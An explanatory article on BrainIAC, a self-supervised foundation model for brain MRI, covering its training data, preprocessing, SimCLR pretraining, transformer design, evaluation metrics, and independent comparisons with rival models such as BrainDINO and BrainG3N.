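# BrainIAC, the Mass General Brigham foundation model for brain MRI

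## What was released, and the problem it addresses

BrainIAC, short for Brain Imaging Adaptive Core, is a neural network for analyzing magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. It learned from scans that had no diagnosis or other annotation. Researchers can use a modest number of annotated scans to adapt it to particular medical questions, such as how old a brain looks or whether a tumor carries a certain mutation. A team at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital system that includes Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published the model in the journal *Nature Neuroscience* on February 5, 2026.

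### The announcement

The paper's first author is Divyanshu Tak, and its corresponding author is Benjamin Kann, an associate professor of radiation oncology at Harvard Medical School. Both belong to the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) program, which brings together investigators from Mass General Brigham's hospitals, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard's schools of medicine and public health, according to the program's *About AIM*. Tak, Garomsa and colleagues described an earlier version of the model in a December 2024 preprint, *A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis*. That version used a different network and covered four tasks, compared with seven in the published version.

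In its press release, *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*, Mass General Brigham claimed that BrainIAC can identify brain age, predict dementia risk, detect tumor mutations and predict survival with brain cancer. It also claimed that the model beat three "more conventional, task-specific AI frameworks" and did especially well where training data were scarce or the task was hard. Kann said that building BrainIAC into imaging protocols could help clinicians personalize care. Mass General Brigham said the model still needs to be tested on other imaging methods and larger datasets.

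Some of this wording is less precise than the study. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain MRIs and AI predict brain age, cancer survival, and other diseases* names the three models compared with BrainIAC, and only one was a plain network trained from scratch. The other two, MedicalNet and BrainSegFounder, had already been trained on other medical scans, so BrainIAC was tested against stronger models than the phrase "task-specific" suggests. Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* says the model was "trained on nearly 49,000" scans, but that figure includes the scans used for testing.

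The team also released the model. AIM-KannLab's *BrainIAC*, the code repository of Kann's laboratory, provides the trained network, versions adapted to the tasks, and a link to a website where users can upload scans. All of these are for non-commercial academic research only.

### A brain scan as data

To a computer, an MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell, called a voxel, represents a small block of tissue, and its number sets how bright that block appears. Kaczmarek, Szeto and colleagues (2025) write in *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* that most 3D brain scans have voxels one millimeter on a side and that a lesion can be as small as three voxels. In the preprint, Tak and colleagues fed their network cubes of 128 voxels a side, each containing about 2.1 million numbers.

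A single visit to the scanner usually yields several of these grids. The operator changes the scanner's settings to change the contrast between tissues, and each resulting type of image is called a sequence. Hospitals do not all collect the same sequences. BrainIAC works with four: T1, T2, FLAIR, and contrast-enhanced T1 (T1CE). Tak and colleagues describe T1 as the common choice for studying children's brains and Alzheimer's disease, and T2 as the preferred choice for outlining lesions. Doctors commonly follow a brain tumor's response to treatment with FLAIR, a relative of T2 that suppresses the signal from fluid, and T1CE, which is taken after an injection of gadolinium.

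Conventional MRI produces brightness values on an arbitrary scale, whereas CT reports density on a standard scale with water at zero, as Wiltgen, Voon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intensity scaling of conventional brain magnetic resonance images avoiding cerebral reference regions*. Two scanners running the same sequence will give somewhat different images, and so will one scanner at different times. Simple rescaling generally cannot correct the difference, according to *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions*. Even two scanners of the same model can produce different images because their hardware, software and maintenance differ, according to *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*. Magnet strength also varies, from 1.5 to 7 tesla.

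A neural network trained only on scans from one hospital may base its answers on brightness values that mean something different at another hospital.

### Why labels are scarce

Researchers usually train medical networks by supervised learning, which needs scans paired with the right answers, called labels. The effort needed to obtain a label depends on what it records.

An expert can take 20 to 60 minutes or more to outline a tumor on one multi-sequence brain scan, according to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (Amiruddin, Yordanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers of BraTS, an annual contest for algorithms that outline brain tumors, paired each of 14 neuroradiologists with a student or trainee in 2025 to get outlines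 they could trust. Each pair went over its scans four times, twice by hand and twice by correcting a software-generated draft, with a week between rounds so that they would forget the images. The effort produced 1,200 outlines. Gliomas, tumors that grow from the brain's supporting cells, took the longest to outline.

Software is reducing the time this work takes. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that outlining a glioblastoma, an aggressive glioma, now takes about 3 minutes, down from about 45 in an earlier study at the same institution, though it attributes part of the gain to practice. *Merlin Plus* (2026) reports that when a radiologist corrected software drafts on CT scans, the time fell from 16 minutes to 3 for small tumors and from 52 to 18 for larger ones.

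But drafting software doesn't help with the other labels. A laboratory ordinarily needs tumor tissue to learn whether a glioma has an IDH mutation, a change in the isocitrate dehydrogenase gene that helps define the tumor's type and outlook. A label for one-year survival takes a year to obtain, and rare diseases have few patients. In the preprint, Tak and colleagues had 495 labeled scans for the IDH task, including those they kept back for testing, compared with about 32,000 scans for the label-free stage of training.

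Most earlier tools did one job each, largely because labels were scarce. A research group would gather what labels it could for one question and design a network around them. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that these small, customized models often don't transfer to other clinical uses, and may fail even at their own task when the patients come from a different population or region. Kann said in an interview with Hall (2026), *Can AI Foundation Models Bolster the Amount of Imaging Data*, that patients get millions of brain scans a year, but a single institution often lacks enough labeled ones to build a strong model for any one task.

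Mass General Brigham presented BrainIAC as addressing a lack of public models for broad analysis of brain MRI. That description was more accurate in December 2024 than in February 2026. In September 2025, Kaczmarek and colleagues counted four earlier brain MRI models trained without labels, most of them on only one or two patient groups, and released their own, trained on 44,958 scans. That same month, *A Modality-agnostic Multi-task Foundation Model for Human Brain Imaging* (2025) introduced BrainFM, which handles both MRI and CT. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presents a model that was trained on nearly one million imaging studies and generates discussion of its findings in ordinary language.

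### How a foundation model gets by with fewer labels

Suppose a hospital has 50 scans of glioma patients, each with a laboratory result for the IDH mutation, and wants a network that predicts the result from the scan alone. A network for 3D images typically has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training from scratch means starting with random weights and adjusting them until the network's outputs match the 50 laboratory results. With millions of weights and only 50 results, the network can match the results by memorizing incidental details of those scans, and then fail on new patients.

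A foundation model, a network trained once on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, gives the hospital a better starting point. *General artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and treatment of cancer* contrasts two systems from outside brain imaging. QuantX, on the market since 2017, is used only to help radiologists assess breast lesions, while RETFound was trained on large numbers of unlabeled retinal images and serves as a base for detecting various eye diseases.

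BrainIAC's first stage of training, called pretraining, came before any medical task and used self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the data and needs no human labels. Software made two altered copies of the same piece of a scan, and the network had to produce similar outputs for those two and dissimilar outputs for pieces that did not belong together. Because the software made the copies, the correct matches were already known. Kann told Hall that a network trained this way implicitly learns about the brain's structures and the contrast between its tissues.

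The hospital downloads the encoder, the part of the network that turns a scan into a list of numbers called features. In the preprint's version, the encoder reduced 2.1 million voxels to 2,048 features, about a thousandfold reduction. No feature has a simple label like "tumor size". The hope is that scans that resemble each other in medically relevant ways will have similar features.

The hospital can now use its 50 labels in either of two ways. One is fine-tuning: it attaches a small output layer to the encoder and trains the whole network further on the labeled scans. This changes the encoder too, usually in small steps, so that 50 scans do not wipe out what thousands put there. (In the preprint, Tak and colleagues set the initial step size for BrainIAC at a tenth of the one they used for training from scratch.)

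The other way is to keep a frozen encoder, a set-up that researchers also call a linear probe. The hospital leaves the encoder unchanged, runs each scan through it once, and gets a table with 50 rows, one list of features per patient. It then trains only a small classifier on that table. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

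The f's are the features, the w's are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. A high score means the mutation is probably present. Fine-tuning has more room to improve because it can also change the features. The frozen set-up is the stricter test of pretraining because no choice of weights can recover information about the mutation that the encoder has discarded.

Kann suggested to Hall that other groups could fine-tune BrainIAC with "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred" labeled cases. The hospital with 50 scans is near the bottom of that range.

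### How to read the scores

The hospital then has to test its network on patients who were not in the training data. If the test scans come from a source that supplied no scans for the task's training, they form an external test set. Testing on an external set is more demanding because scans differ so much between hospitals.

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, 10 mutated and 10 unmutated tumors make 100 pairs, and if the mutated tumor scores higher in 80 of them, the AUC is 0.80.

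Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in each class. It keeps a program from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. If 90 of 100 tumors are unmutated, a program that answers "unmutated" every time is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on unmutated tumors and 0% on mutated ones.

Predictions of a quantity need a different measure. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, whether the predictions are too high or too low. A network that gets three patients' ages wrong by 2, 3 and 7 years has an MAE of 4 years.

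The Dice score compares a predicted outline with an expert's. It is twice the number of voxels the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the expert marks 100 voxels, the network marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both outlines, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. A score of 1 is an unrealistic target because experts don't agree that well. For whole tumors, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* gives a typical range of 0.74 to 0.85 between two human raters.

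Any of these scores would vary from one sample of patients to another, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. A network that classifies 40 of 50 scans correctly has an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. A network that classifies 400 of 500 correctly has the same accuracy, but a narrower interval of about 76% to 83%. Small test sets are common in this field, and a gap of a few points between two models on 50 patients may be due to chance.

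### The seven tasks

*Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) groups the tasks these models perform by type of output. BrainIAC's seven tasks fall into three of the groups: classification (choosing a category), regression (estimating a quantity) and segmentation (drawing an outline).

| Task | What the network must produce | Kind | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classification | Whether an image is T1, T2, FLAIR or T1CE | Classification | Balanced accuracy |
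| Brain age | The person's age in years | Regression | MAE |
| Early dementia | Mild cognitive impairment or healthy | Classification | AUC |
| Time to stroke | Days between the stroke and the scan | Regression | MAE |
| IDH mutation | Mutated or unmutated glioma | Classification | AUC |
| Glioblastoma survival | Alive or not one year after treatment | Classification | AUC |
| Tumor segmentation | The outline of a glioma | Segmentation | Dice score |

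The tasks vary widely in difficulty. A trained clinician can identify an MRI sequence at a glance, but Tak and colleagues call predicting a mutation from images alone extremely challenging.

Two of the tasks do less than their names suggest. In "time to stroke", the network estimates how long ago a patient's stroke happened, not when one will occur. The "dementia risk" in the press release is based on distinguishing healthy people from those who already have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Some people with that impairment never develop dementia, so detecting it on a scan is not the same as predicting who will.

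## How BrainIAC was trained

### The scans

BrainIAC's pretraining used 32,015 scans from 16 datasets, according to The Brighter Side of News. The full study used 48,965 scans from 34 datasets. The other 16,950, about a third, were labeled scans used to adapt the network to its seven tasks and to test it. Mass General Brigham's figure of nearly 49,000 includes both groups.

The preprint is not much clearer. For that version, Tak and colleagues gathered 48,519 scans from 35 datasets and pretrained on about 32,000, but in one sentence of their results they write that the 32,000 came from all 35 datasets.

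Both figures are larger than the number of people scanned. Many studies scan the same person repeatedly over several years, and BrainIAC's totals count each sequence separately, so one visit can add four scans. Kaczmarek and colleagues trained a similar model on T1 images alone, using 44,958 scans from 18,759 patients.

Both versions of BrainIAC covered ten medical conditions. The preprint's datasets include people ranging from infants and preschoolers to older adults in the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging. Some contain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, autism or stroke, and others contain scans of children and adults with brain tumors. Most of the datasets come from research projects that share their scans, though a few contain private hospital data.

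The preprint's full pool held 24,504 T1 scans, 15,372 FLAIR, 5,389 T2 and only 3,254 T1CE, the contrast-enhanced images that doctors rely on for brain tumors. If the pretraining set had a similar mix, the encoder was trained on between seven and eight plain T1 scans for every T1CE scan.

### Preparing the scans

In the preprint, Tak and colleagues put every scan through four steps in a fixed order. The model card for a third-party port of AIM-KannLab's published network lists bias-field correction, alignment and skull stripping as requirements for new scans too.

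Bias-field correction came first. An MRI scanner picks up signal better from some parts of the head than others, so brightness varies smoothly across the image and the same tissue can look brighter on one side than the other. An algorithm called N4 estimates this variation and removes it. A large, diffuse abnormality can resemble this variation, in which case N4 partly removes the abnormality too.

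The team then resampled each scan to voxels one millimeter on a side, so that voxel size was the same across datasets. The software calculates each new voxel as a weighted average of nearby voxels in the original scan. This blurs fine detail a little and cannot add detail that the scanner never recorded. If the original slices were 5 millimeters apart, about four in five slices in the resampled scan are estimates.

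Next, Tak and colleagues aligned each scan to the MNI atlas, a standard reference brain. They used rigid alignment, which shifts and turns the scan but doesn't stretch it. This removes differences in head position but keeps each brain's size and shape, which matters because shrinkage is a sign of both aging and dementia. Other kinds of alignment stretch or warp each brain to fit the atlas, which erases some of that individual variation.

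The last step was skull stripping. A program called HD-BET finds the brain and sets everything else to zero, including the skull, scalp and eyes. The network then can't base its answers on irrelevant features such as the thickness of the scalp. But it can't be used for disease outside the brain, a limit that Tak and colleagues acknowledge. Skull stripping can also fail near a tumor or other abnormality and remove tissue that matters.

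The model card adds two more steps for the published version: resizing the scan to 96 voxels a side and scaling its intensities. The scaling replaces each brightness value x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average brightness of the scan's nonzero voxels and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose one scanner gives brain tissue an average of 400 and a spread of 100, and another gives the same tissue 800 and 200. A voxel of 500 on the first scanner and a voxel of 1,000 on the second both become 1. The formula corrects only differences of this simple kind. It also depends on the disease itself, since a large bright tumor raises the average and makes healthy tissue come out darker.

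In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how long such preparation takes and how much it helps. They pretrained one network design on the same 20,000 scans at different levels of preparation, using methods other than BrainIAC's SimCLR. Without proper intensity scaling, training broke down during the first pass through the scans. Scaling and a common voxel grid fixed this and took about 5 seconds per scan. Adding bias-field correction, skull stripping and alignment raised the time to 89 seconds per scan. At that rate, preparing BrainIAC's 32,015 pretraining scans one after another would take about 33 days.

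The extra preparation rarely produced a clear benefit. In 24 comparisons between the basic level and the best-scoring one, Pang and colleagues found only one difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest apparent gain was in recognizing cognitive impairment, with a frozen encoder's AUC rising from 0.68 to 0.75 under full preparation. That test had only 235 scans, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

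Preparing scans differently for pretraining and later use did more harm. When Pang and colleagues pretrained an encoder on fully prepared scans and then gave it lightly prepared ones, its AUC for cognitive impairment fell from 0.75 to 0.64. BrainIAC also learned from heavily prepared scans, so a hospital that skips preparation steps may get worse features from it.

### Learning by matching

BrainIAC used SimCLR, a training method originally designed for photographs, to learn to match altered copies of scan regions. Software crops one region from each scan in a batch and makes two altered copies of it. A small additional network, the projection head, turns the encoder's features for each copy into a list of numbers, z. Training adjusts the encoder and the projection head according to how similar the z's are.

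The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The size of the adjustment comes from a formula called NT-Xent, short for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who also used SimCLR, give it as follows for a copy i whose match is j:

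loss(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i, so it includes the match. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction can be read as the probability the network assigns to the correct match, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

Take a batch of two scans, which yields four copies. Each copy has one match and two non-matches. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the match and 0.2 and 0.1 for the non-matches, and the temperature is 0.5:

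- The match contributes exp(0.8/0.5) = exp(1.6) = 4.95.
- The non-matches contribute exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(0.2) = 1.22.
- The fraction is 4.95/(4.95 + 1.49 + 1.22) = 0.65.
- The loss is −ln(0.65), or about 0.44.

If further training raises the similarity of the match to 0.9 and lowers those of the non-matches to −0.5 and −0.6, the three terms become 6.05, 0.37 and 0.30. The fraction rises to 0.90, and the loss falls to about 0.10. Pulling the match closer and pushing the non-matches away both contribute to the drop.

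Without the pushing, the formula would reward only similar outputs for matching copies, and the encoder could satisfy it by producing the same list for every scan, which would be useless. Under NT-Xent, identical lists make all three terms equal, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10, much higher than in either example.

With the first set of similarities, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.003, because a lead of 0.6 over the nearest non-match then counts as nearly conclusive. At low temperatures, most of the remaining loss comes from non-matches with similarities almost as high as the match's.

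For the preprint, Tak and colleagues used batches of 32 scans, so each copy had one match and 62 non-matches. An encoder that could not tell them apart would have a loss of ln(63), or about 4.14. Training went through the scans 200 times and took about 72 hours on one graphics processor.

SimCLR has no information about which scans are medically alike. It counts scans of two healthy 70-year-olds as a non-match, and does the same for a T1 and a FLAIR scan of one person if both are in the same batch. The formula pushes the scans in each pair apart, although a doctor might want them close together. The hope is that similar scans will still end up nearer to each other than dissimilar ones, because the encoder has to describe all of them with the same limited set of features.

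### What the network learns to ignore

Two copies of a region differ only in the alterations that the software made. To match them, the encoder has to produce features that those alterations barely change. The choice of alterations therefore determines what information the features can leave out.

In the preprint, the software flipped images at random, blurred them, added noise, and shifted, rotated and rescaled them. It also cropped them and resized the crops to the standard dimensions. The blur and noise train the encoder to handle differences in image quality between scanners, and the shifts and rotations train it to handle imperfect alignment.

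Some of these alterations also affect medically useful information. Flipping makes the encoder less sensitive to left and right, although the side of a stroke or tumor can matter a great deal to a patient. Blurring may make it less sensitive to very small lesions. Rescaling and resized crops make the same structure differ in size between the two copies, which weakens the signal from absolute size. Rigid alignment had preserved that signal, which is useful for estimating age and recognizing dementia. Fine-tuning the encoder can restore some of its sensitivity to these features, but training a classifier on a frozen encoder cannot.

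The preprint's list doesn't include changes to brightness or contrast, though other teams have used them. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), a report on a contest for such models, describes a SimCLR entry from the team McGill_PVG that changed brightness and contrast, each with a probability of 80%. Such changes should help an encoder handle images from unfamiliar scanners, but they could also make it worse at telling sequences apart, since T1, T2 and FLAIR images of the same brain differ mainly in contrast.

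### The vision transformer

The published encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into blocks and calculates how much each block should use information from each of the others. According to the model card, the network takes a cube 96 voxels on each side and divides it into 216 blocks of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels.

Each block contains 4,096 brightness values. The network multiplies them by a table of learned weights to get 768 numbers, then adds to each one a number that depends on the block's position in the cube. The resulting list of 768 numbers is called a token.

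The 216 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two stages. The first is attention, in which every token collects information from the others. The network derives three shorter lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The share that token i takes from token j is

share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where the sum runs over all 216 tokens m, and d is the length of the lists. A token whose key fits the query well gets a large share, and token i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by their shares. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different learned weights and with lists of 64 numbers, so it can track several kinds of relationship at once. In the second stage, a small network processes each token separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and compressing it again.

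The encoder has roughly 88 million weights. These 12 layers contain 85 million of them, about 7.1 million each. Another 3.1 million are used to turn blocks into tokens, and about 0.2 million encode the blocks' positions.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps the first of the 216 tokens as its summary of the scan and, for most tasks, drops the rest. That token represents a corner of the cube, which usually contains no brain after skull stripping. It can still summarize the scan because it receives information from the other blocks in each of the 12 layers.

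The cube is small for a brain scan. At one millimeter per voxel, the standard atlas measures roughly 180 to 220 voxels in each direction, so fitting a whole aligned scan into 96 voxels a side makes each voxel about 2 millimeters wide. A lesion only three voxels in size at the original resolution could disappear, a risk Kaczmarek and colleagues raise about low-resolution models in general. A larger cube would take more computation, because attention compares every token with every other. The cube's 216 tokens require 46,656 comparisons each time. A cube of 128 voxels a side would have 512 tokens and require 262,144, more than five times as many.

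### Combining sequences and attaching a task

The encoder accepts one sequence at a time. The configuration file for the preprint's model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, also lists a single input channel. But predicting an IDH mutation requires two sequences, FLAIR and T1CE, and predicting survival requires all four.

In the preprint, Tak and colleagues ran each sequence through the same encoder and averaged the resulting lists of features. The averaged list is the same length however many sequences there are, but it doesn't show which sequence a value came from. If a feature is 0.9 on T1CE and 0.1 on FLAIR, the average is 0.5, the same as if the two values were swapped.

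When Hollet, Robinson and colleagues (2026) retested the published encoder in *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status*, they joined the lists end to end instead, turning two lists of 768 features into one of 1,536. This keeps track of which list each value came from, but a classifier then has twice as many weights to learn from the same number of patients.

The combined features go into a task head, the part of the network that produces the answer. Its last layer has one output when the task is answering a yes-or-no question or predicting age, and four when the task is identifying the MRI sequence. The head starts with random weights because pretraining does not include the task. In the preprint, the head also had an intermediate layer connecting 2,048 features to 2,048 units, which added about 4.2 million new weights. Hollet and colleagues' linear probe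 had only 1,536 weights and a constant.

Outlining a tumor requires a label for every voxel, so a single summary token is not enough. For this task, the published model uses a decoder called UNETR, which builds features from all the blocks back up into a full-size grid. In *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BrainIAC on outlining tumors. They repeated the weights of its first layer for each sequence and rescaled them so that the encoder could read all four sequences together without new pretraining.

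### From the preprint to the published version

The two versions of BrainIAC share a name and a pretraining method, but they are different networks.

| | Preprint, December 2024 | Published version, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for pretraining | About 32,000 | 32,015 |
| Scans in the whole study | 48,519 from 35 datasets | 48,965 from 34 datasets |
| Pretraining method | SimCLR | SimCLR |
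| Encoder | ResNet50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B) |
| Input | 128 × 128 × 128 voxels | 96 × 96 × 96 voxels |
| Features per scan | 2,048 | 768 |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Its early layers therefore respond only to local patterns, and later layers combine these into larger ones. *RN-D3*, a study of radiation damage on brain MRI, contrasts this approach with transformers, which compare every part of the image with every other from the start. That could help with changes spread across the whole brain. But a transformer has to learn from data what a convolutional network has built in, such as that neighboring voxels are usually related.

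In the preprint, Tak and colleagues wrote that transformers were often too demanding to run on 3D images and left them for future work. For the published version, they tested three options for the encoder and chose SimCLR with ViT-B. According to The Brighter Side of News, this combination performed most consistently when labeled examples were scarce. That criterion suits a model meant for hospitals with few labels, but the result doesn't show that the transformer is best when labels are plentiful.

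Kaczmarek and colleagues instead paired SimCLR with a convolutional network because they had far less data than researchers who work with photographs. This model beat a transformer on all of their tasks. But the transformer was pretrained with a different method, so the result doesn't show which type of network works better with SimCLR.

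## How the model was tested, by its authors and by others

### Training on part of the labels

Tak and colleagues tested BrainIAC mainly by fine-tuning it. To find out how many labels the model needs, they set aside some labeled cases for testing in the preprint and trained on 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the rest. They tested every resulting network on the same set-aside cases. Because the test cases didn't change, a higher score after training on more data comes from the extra labels or from luck in which cases made up the smaller subsets.

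The same percentage means very different amounts of data in the preprint's four tasks:

| Task | All training cases | 10% of them | Test cases | External test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classification | 5,005 | 500 | 876 | None |
| Brain age | 3,882 | 388 | 1,296 | 1,072 |
| IDH mutation | 396 | 40 | 99 | None |
| Glioblastoma survival | 534 | 53 | 134 | 134 |

Ten percent of the brain-age data is almost as much as the entire training set for IDH mutation. Only the smaller training subsets in the IDH and survival tasks test Kann's suggested range of a few dozen to a couple of hundred cases. Those two tasks also have the smallest test sets. With 99 test cases, the 95% interval for the preprint's best IDH score ran from 0.61 to 0.90.

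For the published version, the team extended the design to seven tasks and added few-shot tests, according to The Brighter Side of News. In these tests, the network learned from one or five labeled examples per class. One example per class means four images for sequence classification and two cases for the IDH task, one mutated and one not, so one unusual tumor can change the result.

The team also tested the model on all seven tasks with its encoder frozen. The Brighter Side of News calls the results strong but gives no scores. Scores would be useful because most outside groups have tested BrainIAC with the encoder frozen.

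In the preprint, Tak and colleagues also imitated MRI faults by changing the contrast of scans, making their brightness uneven, or adding Gibbs artifacts, which are ripples beside sharp edges. BrainIAC generally held up better than the comparison models, most clearly when predicting IDH mutation and survival. On sequence classification and brain age, where training data were plentiful, its advantage was marginal and its performance declined much as theirs did. Simulated faults are a useful check, but scans from another hospital can differ in many ways at once.

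### What BrainIAC had to beat

The simplest comparison model was a network trained from scratch. In the preprint, it used the same ResNet50 design and the same labeled scans as BrainIAC, so any advantage BrainIAC shows over it probably comes from pretraining.

The training settings differed slightly, though. The from-scratch network took larger initial steps on sequence classification and brain age. That is reasonable, since random weights need more adjustment, but the network might have done better with another setting.

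The size of BrainIAC's lead depends on how good this baseline is. On the IDH task, the preprint's from-scratch network reached an AUC of 0.61 with all the training data, and BrainIAC reached 0.76. Pang and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch on the same collection of 495 glioma cases and got 0.79. Their test splits and scan preparation differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a large lead over one from-scratch network doesn't mean that every such network would do badly.

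The second comparison model, MedicalNet, is a 2019 network pretrained for 3D medical images in general. Tak and colleagues suspected that MRI's brightness values and the brain's anatomy are distinctive enough to require their own model. They tested this fairly directly in the preprint, where both sets of pretrained weights were used in the same ResNet50 architecture with the same learning rate. The published BrainIAC is a transformer, which can't use weights made for a ResNet50, so any advantage over MedicalNet could come from the different architecture as well as from the pretraining.

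The team added a comparison with BrainSegFounder, a 2024 foundation model for brain images, for the published version. Its developers built it for segmentation, so it is a natural baseline for outlining tumors, but the other six tasks lie outside its main purpose.

BrainIAC beat all three models, which is good evidence that its pretraining helps, particularly when labels are scarce. But none of the three was built as a general model for brain MRI, so the results don't show that BrainIAC is the best model of that kind. They also don't show that it would beat a program that specialists had carefully tuned for a single task.

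### BrainDINO: nearly the same tasks, with the encoder frozen

Two teams with rival models have since tested BrainIAC on many tasks. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues at Emory University, the University of Chicago and two other institutions introduced BrainDINO. They pretrained it on 6.6 million two-dimensional slices from more than 51,000 brain scans in 20 datasets.

BrainDINO's pretraining used two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher. Software cut two large crops and eight small ones from each slice. The student processed all ten crops, and the teacher processed only the two large ones. Training adjusted the student so that its outputs matched the teacher's, while the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's. The student was also trained to predict the teacher's output for blocks the software had hidden. To describe a whole scan, BrainDINO processes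 128 slices separately and averages their features.

Wu and colleagues compared BrainDINO with BrainIAC, two other brain MRI models (BrainMVP and BM-MAE) and DINOv3, which learned from ordinary photographs. Their tests covered versions of all seven BrainIAC tasks and others, such as recognizing autism and Parkinson's disease and outlining tumors that had spread to the brain. As in the BrainIAC study, they used between 10% and 100% of the training labels.

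The main difference was that Wu and colleagues kept every encoder frozen. For most tasks they trained only a small output network, which for BrainDINO held about 0.6% of all the weights. Outlining needed a larger decoder, which held 22.6% of the weights.

Wu and colleagues also took care to separate training and test data. One of their datasets, from a long-running Alzheimer's study called ADNI, has 2,182 scans of only 382 people. If one person's scans appear in both training and testing, a network can score well by recognizing that person's brain, so they kept all of a person's ADNI scans in the same set. They also kept everyone in their test sets out of BrainDINO's pretraining.

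To measure the effect of freezing the encoder, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on a few tasks, but only for BrainDINO. Fine-tuning brought little or no gain in recognizing Alzheimer's disease and outlining tumors. For brain age, full fine-tuning with all the labels cut the average error from 5.54 years to 3.29. They conclude that a frozen encoder is a practical default. That may be true of BrainDINO, but they did not make this comparison for BrainIAC, whose authors relied mainly on fine-tuning.

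### BrainG3N: 23 tasks on 35,309 scans

In June 2026, Gulluk, Van Criekinge and Gevaert, of Stanford and Ghent universities, presented a rival encoder in *BrainG3N*. Their larger aim was to generate artificial brain scans, for example to show how a patient's brain might look years later. They pretrained the encoder by dividing each scan into 1,200 blocks, hiding 840 and having the network reconstruct them.

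They then compared it with frozen versions of BrainIAC, MedicalNet and BrainSegFounder on 23 tasks. Three match BrainIAC's own tasks: identifying the sequence, estimating age and predicting an IDH mutation. Others include predicting a person's sex, a tumor's grade, scores on memory tests and the make of the scanner. None involves predicting survival, estimating time since a stroke or outlining part of a scan.

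Gulluk and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation instead of a single fixed test set. For each task, they divided the people with labels into five groups, trained a simple classifier or regression on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been the test set once, then averaged the five scores. Because they divided the data by person, no one's scans were in both training and testing in the same round.

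But the comparison favored Gulluk and colleagues' own encoder, because the 35,309 test scans, from 17,399 people, were the same ones they had used to pretrain it. The encoder had no access to the labels during pretraining, but it had already processed the images, an advantage it would not have with a hospital's new patients. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the other models' pretraining data overlapped with these scans to different degrees, from substantially to not at all, so some of the gaps may reflect the data and not the quality of the method.

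They also checked that they were running BrainIAC properly. Its average error in estimating age was 7.33 years in their frozen test, close to the 7.51 years they cite from BrainIAC's authors. This makes a serious set-up mistake less likely, but it is weak confirmation because the two figures come from different sets of scans and could be similar by coincidence.

Both teams had a reason to want BrainIAC to lose, and both reported that their own model won or tied on nearly everything. This isn't evidence of unfair testing, but each team chose the tasks and the scan preparation, and knew its own model best. Both teams also kept BrainIAC frozen, while its authors mainly fine-tuned it. A low score in either paper is therefore evidence about the features BrainIAC learned in pretraining, and much weaker evidence about how well it would do after fine-tuning.

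### Tests by groups with other aims

Pang and colleagues, who were studying scan preparation, also tested BrainIAC on identifying IDH mutations and cognitive impairment, estimating age, and outlining tumors. They kept its weights frozen, as they did for MedicalNet and three other outside encoders, and prepared the scans as each model required. The age test included only people aged 2 to 39, so it didn't cover the brain changes of later life.

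The few-shot tests by Pang and colleagues were more thorough than those by BrainIAC's authors, who reported two settings. For the yes-or-no tasks, Pang and colleagues used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples per class and repeated each test with ten random selections, which reduces the influence of any one unusual example. Their comparison of BrainIAC with their own encoders was less even. For each test, they reported the best score among their 12 encoders, which covered two training methods and six levels of scan preparation, while BrainIAC had only one entry.

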